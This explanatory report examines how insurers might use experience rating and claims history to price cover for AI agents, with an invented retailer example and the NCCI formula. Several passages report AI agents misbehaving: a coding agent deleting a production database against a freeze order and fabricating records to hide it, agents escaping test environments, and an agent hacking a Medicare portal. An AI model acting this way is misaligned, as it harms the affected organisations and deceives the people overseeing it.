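# Experience rating and loss history in insuring AI agents

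## How insurers price a risk and what they now cover for AI agents

Experience rating means setting a policyholder's premium partly by its own past claims. An employer whose workers get hurt more often than is usual for its trade pays more for workers' compensation cover in later years, and an employer with few injuries pays less. To do this, an insurer needs a loss history, a record of claims over a known amount of activity.

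Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as making payments, deleting data or sending messages, with little or no human approval of each step. These agents have hardly any loss history, and the software behind them changes every few months. It is therefore unclear whether insurers can use past claims to price this cover, or whether premiums based on those claims would be a sensible way to decide how much an agent may do unsupervised.

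An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a fixed sum, called the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. The insurer can afford this because it holds many policies whose losses mostly fall at different times, so its total payout is far steadier than any single policyholder's losses.

### A premium for one agent

As an example, an online furniture retailer uses an AI agent to answer complaints, refund customers and pay suppliers' invoices. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and a different company provides the underlying model. The retailer and all its figures are invented.

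An insurer starts from exposure, the amount of activity in which something could go wrong. Insurers usually measure it by payroll when they cover workers' injuries. For the retailer, a natural unit is one refund or payment, and its agent makes 500,000 a year. Claim frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying exposure, frequency and severity gives the expected loss, the average yearly cost of claims if the same year could be repeated many times.

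Suppose that retailers like this one suffer four costly incidents per million transactions, or two a year. Over ten years that makes twenty incidents, and they might look like this:

| Incident | Number in ten years | Cost of each | Retailer bears | Insurer pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate refunds, caught within a day | 15 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Payment of a forged invoice | 4 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
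| Wrong refund rule applied to thousands of orders over a weekend | 1 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The deductible and the policy limit determine the last two columns. The deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, here the first $10,000. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, here $500,000 for any one loss. The retailer therefore bears the full cost of the small incidents, and on the large one it bears the deductible plus the $90,000 beyond the limit.

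The insurer pays $620,000 over the ten years, so its expected loss is $62,000 a year. It sees only five claims on five million transactions, averaging $124,000 each, because the fifteen small incidents never reach it. The weekend of wrong refunds makes up about four-fifths of what it pays, and a claim like that occurs on average once in ten years. If such events happen at random, the chance of going five years without one is about 60%, so this retailer's five-year record would probably not include the kind of event that accounts for most of its risk.

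No insurer could sell the policy for $62,000. It adds loadings, which are charges on top of the expected loss. Say that handling claims and running the office cost $8,000. Say also that the insurer wants $14,000 for bearing a loss that swings so widely from year to year: it must hold capital against bad years, and capital costs money, so rare large losses cost more to insure than steady small ones with the same average. Commission, taxes and profit come out of the premium itself, and if they take 30% of it the sum is

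premium = (62,000 + 8,000 + 14,000) / (1 − 0.30) = $120,000,

or 24 cents a transaction.

The loss ratio is claims divided by premiums. This policy has an expected loss ratio of about 52%, but in most years the actual ratio will be zero or low, and in the year of the bad weekend it will exceed 400%. The insurer may spend part of the $14,000 on reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. A reinsurer might agree to pay the part of any claim above $250,000 in return for a share of the premium.

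Buying the policy can also make the retailer less careful, a problem called moral hazard. The retailer might raise the agent's refund ceiling from $200 to $2,000 to save staff time, knowing that the insurer will pay most of the cost of a mistake. Deductibles and limits reduce moral hazard by leaving the policyholder with part of each large loss.

The Institute for Law & AI describes adverse selection as insurers attracting, and mispricing, too many high-risk clients. Suppose two retailers are the same size. One has a person check every payment over $5,000 and has an expected loss of $30,000; the other checks nothing and has an expected loss of $94,000. The average is $62,000, and if the insurer cannot tell the two apart, it will charge both the class rate, which is the same 24 cents per transaction for everyone in a group of similar risks. The careful retailer then pays about twice its expected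 loss and may well drop the cover, leaving the insurer with the careless one at a price far below its expected loss. To avoid this, the insurer has to find differences within the class. It can inspect safeguards and adjust the price for them (schedule rating), or it can compare claims (experience rating).

### The deployer's own losses and its liability to others

When the retailer's agent pays a forged invoice, the retailer loses its own money, which insurers call a first-party loss. When the agent sends one customer's bank details to another, it harms someone outside the company, who may sue, and whatever the retailer then owes is a liability. Both kinds of loss have happened. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. Air Canada had to honour a discount from a refund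 policy its chatbot had made up.

Both cases appear in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a long report on what insurers would have to build to cover AI agents well. Its 37 authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and several universities and policy institutes, with one author each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only the lead author, Cristian Trout, is responsible for the whole report. According to a note in the report, the other authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

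Trout and three of the report's other authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and two of those three co-founded it. According to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC sells a safety standard for agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and liability insurance priced by how safe the system is. The main argument about pricing in Trout's report is that claims data on agents will go out of date too fast to be of much use alone, so insurers should lean on technical tests. AIUC gains if insurers believe this, because it sells tests and test-based insurance. The argument may still be right, and the report also includes points that a seller of cover might prefer to leave out, such as its view that the worst losses from agents are getting larger. Its economic forecasts deserve more suspicion. AIUC itself produced the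 estimate that $200 billion of American output over a decade depends on insurers doing their part, by shifting one index score in an International Monetary Fund model without access to the full version.

The division between first-party loss and liability is clear, and it determines how much a policy is worth to the retailer. A policy that covers only lawsuits would pay nothing for the forged invoice or the weekend of wrong refunds, which make up almost all of the retailer's expected loss. Trout and colleagues add that many firms will also want cover for business they lose when a supplier's AI fails.

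### Cover that nobody wrote for AI

The retailer probably holds several policies already. General liability insurance covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Cyber insurance covers break-ins to computer systems and their aftermath. Errors and omissions insurance, a form of professional liability cover, pays when faulty work costs a client money. If such a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistake under the policy's general terms. This is called silent coverage. As of March 2026, it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agent risk, according to Trout and colleagues. Few insurers have been recording that exposure, so the figure can only be rough.

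Silent coverage is unreliable. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, explains that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee using access without permission or an attack that takes a server down. If the retailer's agent applies the wrong refund rule all weekend, nobody has broken in, because the retailer deliberately gave the agent its payment credentials. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose firm Armilla AI sells dedicated AI cover, told Reuters that cyber policies will "absolutely" cover some agent losses, and that the hard cases are those with no attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. He has an interest in saying so, but the wording of the policies supports his point.

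The insurer's problem is that it never charged for the risk and may not even have asked about it. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. Nearly half of the underwriters who answered a survey at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five told Deloitte that it had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and underwriters may have picked better-run clients, so the gap does not measure how wrong the underwriters were, but it suggests that many of them are guessing.

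Silent coverage also hides agents' losses in insurers' records. When an insurer pays for an agent's mistake under a cyber policy, it records the payment as a cyber claim, and nobody can later separate that claim from the others to calculate how much agents' mistakes cost.

### Exclusions

Insurers have responded by excluding AI from some policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording for American insurers, and its three generative AI exclusions took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what each removes from a commercial general liability policy. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, arising from generative AI. The second excludes only personal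 and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy covering products and finished work.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That definition includes both an agent built on a language model and a chatbot that only drafts text for a person to read. Trout and colleagues consider it workable for an exclusion but too coarse for a policy meant to cover agents, because a system that acts carries different risks from one that only returns text.

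It is hard to establish how widely insurers use AI exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the insurers that asked state regulators for permission to use them in general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to figures from The Information in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approval does not show that insurers have added the exclusions to their policies, though a lawyer who spoke to Jergler in August 2026 thought the rush of filings would probably lead to adoption. The same month, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force, a number that is hard to interpret without the total number of policies. Rosanes also reported that no admitted product, meaning one sold by an insurer that the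 state licenses and supervises, existed to replace the lost cover.

These exclusions matter little to the furniture retailer, because general liability insurance pays for injuries and damaged property, and an agent that moves money to the wrong place causes neither. The retailer's cover depends on how cyber, crime and professional policies treat the loss, and insurers differ on this. PYMNTS noted that some, including Berkley, had introduced "absolute" AI exclusions for errors and omissions cover and for directors and officers cover, which pays for suits against a company's managers. Claims Journal reported in August that cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI. QBE said that it treats AI as amplifying cyber risk and still covers conventional cyber incidents that AI helped cause. But some executives described talks about narrower exclusions. One would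 apply when a single model causes losses at many firms at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. The retailer's weekend of wrong refunds could easily fall under this second exclusion.

Brokers, who earn their living by placing cover, have argued against broad AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". A colleague of Doyle's made the better argument that AI is becoming so entangled in ordinary business that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. If that is right, a broad exclusion could defeat claims that have little to do with AI, and insurers and policyholders would spend years in court over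 which claims it excludes.

### Policies that name AI

Affirmative coverage explicitly names AI losses and is priced to include them. Some insurers add it to existing policies. Beazley confirmed in September 2026 that its cyber cover includes AI, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy the same week, according to McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026). Cowbell's cyber policy names AI-related incidents in its basic form, with limits up to $10 million. Some British insurers were moving to affirmative wording while American insurers were still focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

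Other insurers sell AI cover as a separate policy. PYMNTS, again relaying The Information, listed Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker among the sellers. Their limits run from $2 million to $50 million and their premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. PYMNTS does not report which premiums go with which limits, so the ranges do not show what a million dollars of cover costs. Trout and colleagues also put the top limit at $50 million. They judge present limits to be ten to a hundred times too small for the largest deployments and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. They believe cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

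Several of the newer policies are for small firms like the retailer. HSB, part of Munich Re, covers small and midsize businesses against lawsuits over their use of AI, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. The retailer would still bear the loss from its own misdirected payments. Cowbell's standalone policy for small American businesses, whose launch Rosanes (2026) reported in November in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, is closer to what the retailer needs because it covers both the business's own losses and claims by others. It applies to an "AI Incident", so the retailer would not have to show that anyone broke into its systems. The summary in Cowbell's *Press Releases* lists three AI-specific factors in its underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and at what price: how well the business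 can observe its AI, how it governs the AI, and how autonomous the AI is. Cowbell is therefore already taking autonomy into account without a claims record.

AIUC ties its insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1. The voice-software company ElevenLabs announced that it was the first to go live with a policy backed by the standard, after its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 categories of risk. The announcement omits the policy's limit and premium, and its account of the tests comes from ElevenLabs, which passed them, and AIUC, which sells the certificate.

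Investors are still funding startups in this field. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million to work on the risks of deploying agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Industry expectations far exceed current sales. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman in 2025 that he expected a $500 billion market by 2030. By comparison, Munich Re estimates that the global cyber insurance market, which is decades old, was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

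### What insurers have paid so far

Almost nothing is public about claims paid for AI agents' mistakes. Doyle, whose firm places insurance for companies across the world, spoke in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date", and Claims Journal had said in August that there was relatively little historical claims data. Neither gave the number of claims or the amount paid. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report how many AI policies they have in force, the premiums they collect and their loss ratios, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. Their proposal suggests that these figures are not readily available.

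Few claims do not necessarily mean few losses. Trout and colleagues cite a count of some 800 lawsuits that American consumers filed over AI in 2025, up 140% on the year before. A lawsuit can take years to lead to a payment, and most standalone AI policies are too new for that to have happened. Cyber and professional policies have presumably covered some agent losses that nobody labelled as such. Other losses will have stayed below the deductible, like fifteen of the retailer's twenty incidents. In the best-known episodes of 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked outside companies, but they caused no reported damage, so insurers had little to pay for.

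Even when a loss reaches an insurer, someone has to establish that the agent caused it. James Li, an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure, says in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents are hard to price because the audit trail is thin and their behaviour is nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions on different days. The retailer's insurer would face both problems after the bad weekend, when it had to decide from the agent's logs whether thousands of wrong refunds came from the model, the retailer's instructions, or an employee who changed a setting on the Friday.

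## What experience rating is and how the formula works

After paying for the retailer's bad weekend, its insurer has to price next year's policy. It could charge the class rate again, on the view that the same thing might have happened to any retailer with an agent, or it could charge this retailer more. An insurer that uses experience rating decides by comparing the policyholder's total claims over the past few years with what an average member of the class would have cost, then multiplying the class premium by a factor that reflects the difference. The factor is 1.00 if claims match expectation, below 1.00 (a discount) if they are lower, and above 1.00 (a surcharge) if they are higher.

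American workers' compensation, which pays medical bills and lost wages after injuries at work, has one of the oldest and best documented versions of experience rating. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), a rating bureau, collects payroll and claims data from insurers in most states and calculates the factor, which it calls an experience modification, or mod. According to NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020), 740,000 employers qualified in 2019, and the bureau calculates 1.2 million mods a year.

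### Class, schedule and retrospective rating

Experience rating starts from a class rate, which in workers' compensation depends on the kind of work. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide for employers, gives the example of a roofing company that pays $200,000 in wages to roofers and $70,000 to office staff. At class rates of $63.17 and $0.75 per $100 of payroll, the company's premium is $126,865 before its mod is applied and $158,581 with a mod of 1.25.

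Schedule rating adjusts the same premium without using claims, so a retailer that has a person check every large payment could get a discount on its first day of cover, before it has any record.

In retrospective rating, the policyholder pays a provisional premium, and after the policy year ends the insurer recalculates it from that year's losses, usually between an agreed minimum and maximum. A retailer with this arrangement would owe more for the year of the bad weekend. Under experience rating, that year's premium would stay the same, the insurer would bear the loss, and only later premiums would rise.

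### Why insurers do it

NCCI gives two reasons for experience rating. The first is that it makes premiums more accurate, because employers in the same class differ and their own records show some of the difference. If insurers charged only class rates, they would compete for the employers that cost less than average and avoid the rest. The second is that employers who know their claims will raise their premiums have a reason to prevent injuries and help injured staff return to work. A later section reviews the evidence on whether employers respond with real safety improvements.

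Experience rating's two aims, predicting losses and encouraging care, can conflict. An insurer should give little weight to events that were mostly bad luck if it wants to predict next year's losses, but it should charge for whatever the policyholder could have prevented if it wants to encourage care. A rare disaster may be both preventable and a poor guide to next year's losses, and NCCI's formula treats it as a poor guide.

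### The formula, step by step

The calculation usually covers the three policy years before the most recent one, which is left out because insurers need time to value its claims. For a mod that takes effect on 1 January 2021, NCCI uses the policies that began in January 2017, 2018 and 2019. The last of these policies ended a year before the mod takes effect. That delay matters little for a roofing company, but an AI agent's underlying model may have changed several times by then.

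The bureau calculates expected losses by multiplying the employer's payroll in each class by an expected loss rate. In the guide's worksheet, a payroll of $250,000 at $3.50 per $100 gives expected losses of $8,750. The total over all classes, E, is the losses an average employer with the same payrolls would have had.

The bureau divides each actual claim at a fixed amount called the split point. The part up to that point is the primary loss, and the part above it is the excess loss. With a split point of $20,000, a $50,000 claim has $20,000 of primary loss and $30,000 of excess. The bureau also divides expected losses into expected primary and expected excess, using a ratio for each class.

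The split lets NCCI give more weight to how often an employer has accidents than to how much each one costs. Its guide compares an employer that had one $50,000 loss with a similar employer that had ten losses totaling $50,000. NCCI expects the second employer to cost more in future, because any of the ten small accidents could have been a large one in slightly different circumstances.

The formula counts primary losses in full but only a fraction, W, of actual excess losses. For the remaining 1 − W, the bureau uses expected excess losses, as if that part of the record had been average. W mostly rises with the employer's size. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Advisory Loss Costs* lists values that took effect in July 2026: 0.16 for an employer with $100,000 in expected losses, about 0.50 at $925,000 and 0.88 for the largest employers.

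The **ballast (B)** is a sum that the bureau adds to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which pulls the result towards 1.00. In Texas the ballast is $32,430 for every employer with expected losses up to about $254,000, so it steadies small employers' results most.

Together these give

mod = (actual primary + W × actual excess + (1 − W) × expected excess + B) / (E + B).

The formula still has this form. The manual that O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues (2024) filed in Texas, for use from July 2025, has the same components, though it combines the third and fourth terms of the numerator into one "stabilizing value". The North Carolina Rate Bureau, which produces its own mods for employers that operate only in that state, uses the same formula with different letters.

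Rearranging the formula makes it easier to read:

mod = 1 + [(actual primary − expected primary) + W × (actual excess − expected excess)] / (E + B).

Each dollar of primary loss above what was expected raises the mod by 1/(E + B), and each dollar of excess loss raises it by only W times that amount.

### Two employers with the same total losses

This example uses an employer with expected primary losses of $40,000, expected excess losses of $60,000, a ballast of $20,000, a W of 0.1 and a split point of $20,000. The numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic. The denominator is $120,000. The table shows the mod for three possible records.

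| | No claims | One claim of $200,000 | Ten claims of $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual primary | $0 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| W × actual excess | $0 | $18,000 | $0 |
| (1 − W) × expected excess | $54,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Ballast | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Numerator | $74,000 | $112,000 | $274,000 |
| Mod | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.28 |

The employer lost $200,000 in both the second and third columns, twice what was expected. It still gets a 7% discount after one large claim, but pays more than double the class rate after ten small ones.

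The large claim raised the mod, which would have been 0.62 without it. But slightly more than half of the increase comes from having had a claim at all. A single $20,000 claim would have produced a mod of 0.78, and making the claim ten times larger adds only another 0.15.

With the same expected losses and the actual Texas values for an employer of this size, the mods are 0.63, 0.86 and 1.88. The large claim counts for even less there because Texas excludes the part of any claim above $113,500. The manual also caps the mod, in Texas at 6.77 for this employer and at about 1.67 for one with expected losses of $10,000.

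NCCI discounts large losses. A small employer may go years without a claim and then have one that costs many times its annual premium, but that claim is weak evidence that its workplace is more dangerous than others. According to the guide, very large losses are so infrequent that counting them in full would make the mod a worse predictor.

Washington State, which runs its own system, gets a similar result without a sharp split. Under a rule published by the Washington State Legislature, the primary share of a claim shrinks gradually as the claim grows. With the rule's amended figures, a $30,000 claim is about 93% primary and a $200,000 claim is about 26% primary.

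An insurer might also estimate a policyholder's claim frequency and average claim size separately and multiply them, but then a small extra claim can lower the premium. Suppose a policyholder has two claims of $100,000, as many as the insurer expected, followed by a third for $1,000. The average size falls from $100,000 to $67,000. If the insurer gives half weight to the policyholder's own frequency and half to the class's, its frequency estimate rises only from 2 claims to 2.5, so the predicted cost falls from $200,000 to $167,500. *Can a small additional claim lower the premium?* (2026) calls the requirement that rules this out the credibility order: if one history is at least as bad as another in every period, the losses predicted from it must be at least as high. An extra claim cannot lower the premium under NCCI's formula because it never reduces the numerator.

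### How well the mod predicts

Evans (2021), in *The Recent Review and Changes to the National Council on Compensation Insurance's … Experience Rating Plan*, describes the main test NCCI can use to check whether mods predict losses. Analysts sort employers by mod into five groups with the same number of employers and compare the groups' later losses. If mods predict losses, the groups with higher mods will have higher losses relative to class premiums. If the mods are also the right size, these differences will disappear when analysts compare losses with mod-adjusted premiums.

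For policies from 2006, three-fifths of employers had mods below about 0.94, because most had few claims and a minority had many. The mods adjusted premiums fairly well, but employers with higher mods still had slightly higher losses relative to their adjusted premiums. Employers with bad records were therefore paying slightly too little, because the formula gave individual records too little weight. NCCI attributed this to the split point, which had stayed at $5,000 while the average claim more than doubled, so a shrinking share of each claim counted in full.

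In response, NCCI raised the split point over three years to $15,000 plus inflation and tied later increases to claim costs. It has since moved to a separate split point for each state, chosen so that about 40% of expected losses are primary, according to *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*, a document from the Oregon workers' compensation insurer SAIF. The Texas split point is now $16,000.

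The bureau was testing its own plan, but it compared the plan's predictions with later losses, which is the right comparison. The tests also depended on claims from a very large number of employers. Even with that much data, and in a line of business where the main change was that claims became more expensive, the plan became less accurate for years before NCCI corrected it.

### The same formula applied to the retailer

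Suppose an insurer used this formula for AI agents, with the W, ballast and split point from the example. Over three years, it would expect an average of 1.5 claims on the furniture retailer's policy and would expect to pay $186,000, of which $30,000 is primary loss and $156,000 is excess. The class premium is $120,000 a year.

| Claims in three years | Mod | Yearly premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.78 | $93,000 |
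| One forged invoice (insurer pays $30,000) | 0.88 | $106,000 |
| One weekend of wrong refunds (insurer pays $500,000) | 1.11 | $133,000 |

If each claim stays in the record for three years, the forged invoice costs the retailer about $37,000 in extra premium, which is more than the insurer paid for it. The retailer would save money by bearing that loss itself instead of filing a claim. The bad weekend costs it about $119,000 in extra premium, less than a quarter of what the insurer paid. The formula would therefore give the retailer a strong reason to prevent forged invoices and a much weaker one to prevent bad weekends, which make up four-fifths of the insurer's expected cost.

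If the insurer raised W so that large losses counted for more, the premium would depend mostly on luck. With W at 1, the retailer would pay about a tenth of the class rate after three years without a claim and two and a half times the class rate after a bad weekend, though its underlying risk is the same in both cases. Whatever the value of W, three years of one retailer's claims are not good evidence about a one-in-ten-year event.

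The deductible makes this harder because it keeps the retailer's duplicate refunds from becoming claims, and NCCI's method works best when there are many small claims to count.

### Bonus-malus scales

Car insurers in many countries use a simpler kind of experience rating called a bonus-malus scale. Drivers move towards lower premiums on the scale after years without a claim and towards higher premiums after claims. Many of these scales count claims and ignore how much each one cost, so they give frequency even more weight relative to severity than NCCI does.

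*Varying risk exposure in auto insurance* (2026) applies a scale with levels from 95 to 104 to a set of car insurance data, so that a single number represents each driver's whole claims record. Drivers with few or no claims are near 95, those with several can reach 104, and the middle of the scale is around 100. One weakness the paper notes is that drivers who know a recent claim will raise their premium may be more inclined to cancel the policy.

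A driver can escape a bad record by switching insurers if the new insurer cannot see it. NCCI prevents employers from doing the same by calculating each employer's mod from the reports of all its insurers. If a business is sold, its record of past claims usually passes to the new owner. NCCI also combines the records of companies under the same majority ownership.

### Whether insurers of AI agents use a claims-based factor

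No insurer is publicly known to multiply the premium for an AI agent by a factor calculated from the policyholder's own claims. The methods that insurers and their advisers have disclosed look much more like schedule rating. Cowbell's three factors (observability, governance and autonomy) are all features of the insured business. AIUC has its clients' systems attacked to find weaknesses (red teaming). The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview about the company, presents the results as a way to price risks with little or no loss history.

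Trout and colleagues propose a similar pricing method. They would estimate expected loss from test scores, which they call "quasi-actuarial data", and from records of how much the policyholder uses AI. They would then adjust for the system's specifications, its safeguards and the sector, and add a charge for losses that could hit many policies at once. These inputs do not include the policyholder's own claims. Trout and colleagues also want an industry body to write a rating schedule for agents, modelled on the one ISO uses to grade towns' fire protection.

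Some insurers may still consider past losses informally. AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* lists claims history among five factors that it says insurers are converging on. The site is anonymous, so this is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because application forms for business insurance routinely ask about earlier losses. An underwriter who reads the answer and adds 10% to the premium by judgement is using the applicant's loss history, but without a formula that anyone could test as NCCI tests its mods.

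An insurer that wanted such a formula would first need E, the expected losses of an average deployer with the same amount of activity. NCCI bases its figure on the pooled claims of hundreds of thousands of employers. Nobody has a comparable pool for agents, so an insurer that knew the retailer had one claim in three years would still have no sound way to tell whether that was good or bad. NCCI applies a mod of 1.00 to a new business with no usable data.

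## What counts as loss history for an AI agent

Before insurers can pool claims for agents, they have to agree on what to count. A claim is a policyholder's request for payment under its policy. An incident is an event in which an agent's action causes harm, whether or not anyone asks an insurer to pay. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent tries to pay a forged invoice and the bank blocks the payment.

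Claims and incidents do not match one to one. A customer can sue the furniture retailer over a refund that the agent handled correctly, and the retailer's liability insurer may have to pay for lawyers even though there was no incident. One incident can also lead to one claim or thousands. The weekend of wrong refunds cost $600,000 across thousands of orders. If the policy treats the weekend as one loss, the insurer pays $500,000. If it treats each wrong refund as a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing because each is below the $10,000 deductible, and the retailer's claims record stays empty. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider stating in their policies when several losses count as one. Until insurers agree on this, two of them could record the same weekend differently.

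The same event can be an incident on one party's record and a near miss on another's. Li describes a flaw in Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents post and humans only read. Researchers found a database key exposed in the site's source code. Anyone with the key could have rewritten the posts thousands of agents were reading and acting on. The key also exposed 35,000 email addresses. The flaw was an incident for the people whose addresses leaked, but only a near miss for an agent's owner if nobody tampered with the posts the agent read.

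### How incidents drop out of the record

A failing agent may go unnoticed because it can keep producing plausible but wrong output without crashing. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refunds a $6 delivery charge on one transaction in fifty. That is 10,000 mistakes a year costing $60,000, about as much as the insurer expects to pay on the whole policy. Each one looks like an ordinary refund, so the retailer will probably not notice unless it audits a sample. Monitoring software can catch some of these errors, so a careful firm may have a longer list of known incidents than a careless one.

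Firms also keep quiet about failures they do notice. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes this problem in cyber insurance. American states required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which companies usually hid for fear of bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators. Most early cyber policies therefore covered only data breaches, for which insurers had at least some figures. Companies also have no duty to report many AI incidents, and a misdirected payment is much easier to hide than a car crash.

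A policyholder has a reason to tell its insurer about a loss, because it wants the insurer to pay for it. Experience rating weakens that reason because the extra premium can exceed what the insurer pays, as it did for the retailer's forged invoice.

Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses a model to find a software flaw and write the code that exploits it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

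Lawsuits enter a loss history late, and the details of many never become fully public because the parties settle out of court. The insurer that pays a settlement knows the amount, but its competitors may not. In July 2024 a California court allowed a discrimination case over hiring software made by Workday to proceed, and held that both Workday and an employer using the software could be liable. Ten months later the case had only been certified as a nationwide collective action. An insurer pricing Workday's policy in the meantime could have recorded only an estimate of the loss.

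Lawyers can also keep the cause of a loss out of the file. Cyber insurers supply lawyers to oversee investigations, and according to Schwarcz and Wolff, these lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because an opponent could use that record in court. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information.

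Even a thorough investigation may fail to establish whether the model or the deployer caused the loss. An investigator would have to rerun the agent's prompts on the underlying model without the deployer's software, then check any data the deployer used to adapt the model, the documents the agent looked up, and the deployer's standing instructions. This work is possible only if the deployer kept logs from the start, and Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify it. Because the same prompt can produce different actions, a rerun without errors would not rule out the model as the cause. The evidence may also have disappeared, for example if the agent followed malicious instructions on a web page that has since changed.

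Contracts can determine who pays even when nobody knows who caused the loss. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that vendors cap their liability, which leaves the remaining risk with the businesses that deploy their systems. A deployer's loss history may therefore include losses caused by a flaw in the model.

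### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament:

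| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent, which is researching medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one government body, then hacks Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an agency inbox meant for security tips from the public |
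| 11 September | Agency staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that its portal has the flaw |

Australia's prime minister made the breach public the following week, about three months after it happened.

Suppose the portal had belonged to a private company with a cyber policy that ran to 30 June. The breach came eleven days before the policy ended, and the insurer would have renewed it on a clean record. In September the company might have claimed for the cost of investigating and repairing the flaw. The claim would probably have been modest, because OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted data. The insurer would have filed the claim as unauthorised access through a software flaw. The company would have known that an AI agent was responsible only because OpenAI told it.

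OpenAI's own liability record might show nothing. The company apologised and committed money to improving cyber defences, but a voluntary payment is not an insurance claim. An actuary working only from claims would see at most a repair bill, and would miss the more useful information that an agent hacked a government system while doing an ordinary research task.

It is also unclear whose record the breach belongs on. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the breach as occurring during internal training and evaluation. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company said the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. If the retailer's agent ran on one of OpenAI's public models, the retailer could reasonably object to paying more because of this breach.

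### Whose record it is

Suppose the retailer and a software company use the same version of the same model. The software company's agent edits code and has access to customers' databases, and it deletes a database, at a cost of $2 million. Whether that loss affects the retailer's premium depends on who or what the loss history belongs to.

If the record belongs to the model version, the retailer pays more because of the deletion, even though its own agent cannot access a database. Such a record would draw on a lot of activity, but Trout and colleagues warn that two systems built on one model can fail in radically different ways, depending on their safeguards, instructions and setting. The record would also start over with each new version.

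If the record belongs to the agent product, the deletion does not affect the retailer, because a refund agent and a coding agent are different products. If a vendor sells the refund agent to 300 retailers of the same size, together they would have about 150 insured claims a year, while this retailer alone has one every two years. But a shop that caps refunds at $200 would share a record with one that caps them at $2,000, so the more careful shop would pay for the other's losses. A firm that builds its own agent would have no product record to share.

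In workers' compensation, the loss record belongs to the employer, and the equivalent for an AI agent is the deployer. This puts the cost on the firm that decides what its agent may do and who checks it. The deletion stays on the software company's record. But one firm's record contains little data and may mix unrelated jobs. If the retailer has a second agent negotiate with suppliers, two years of refunds without a claim are poor evidence of how that agent will perform.

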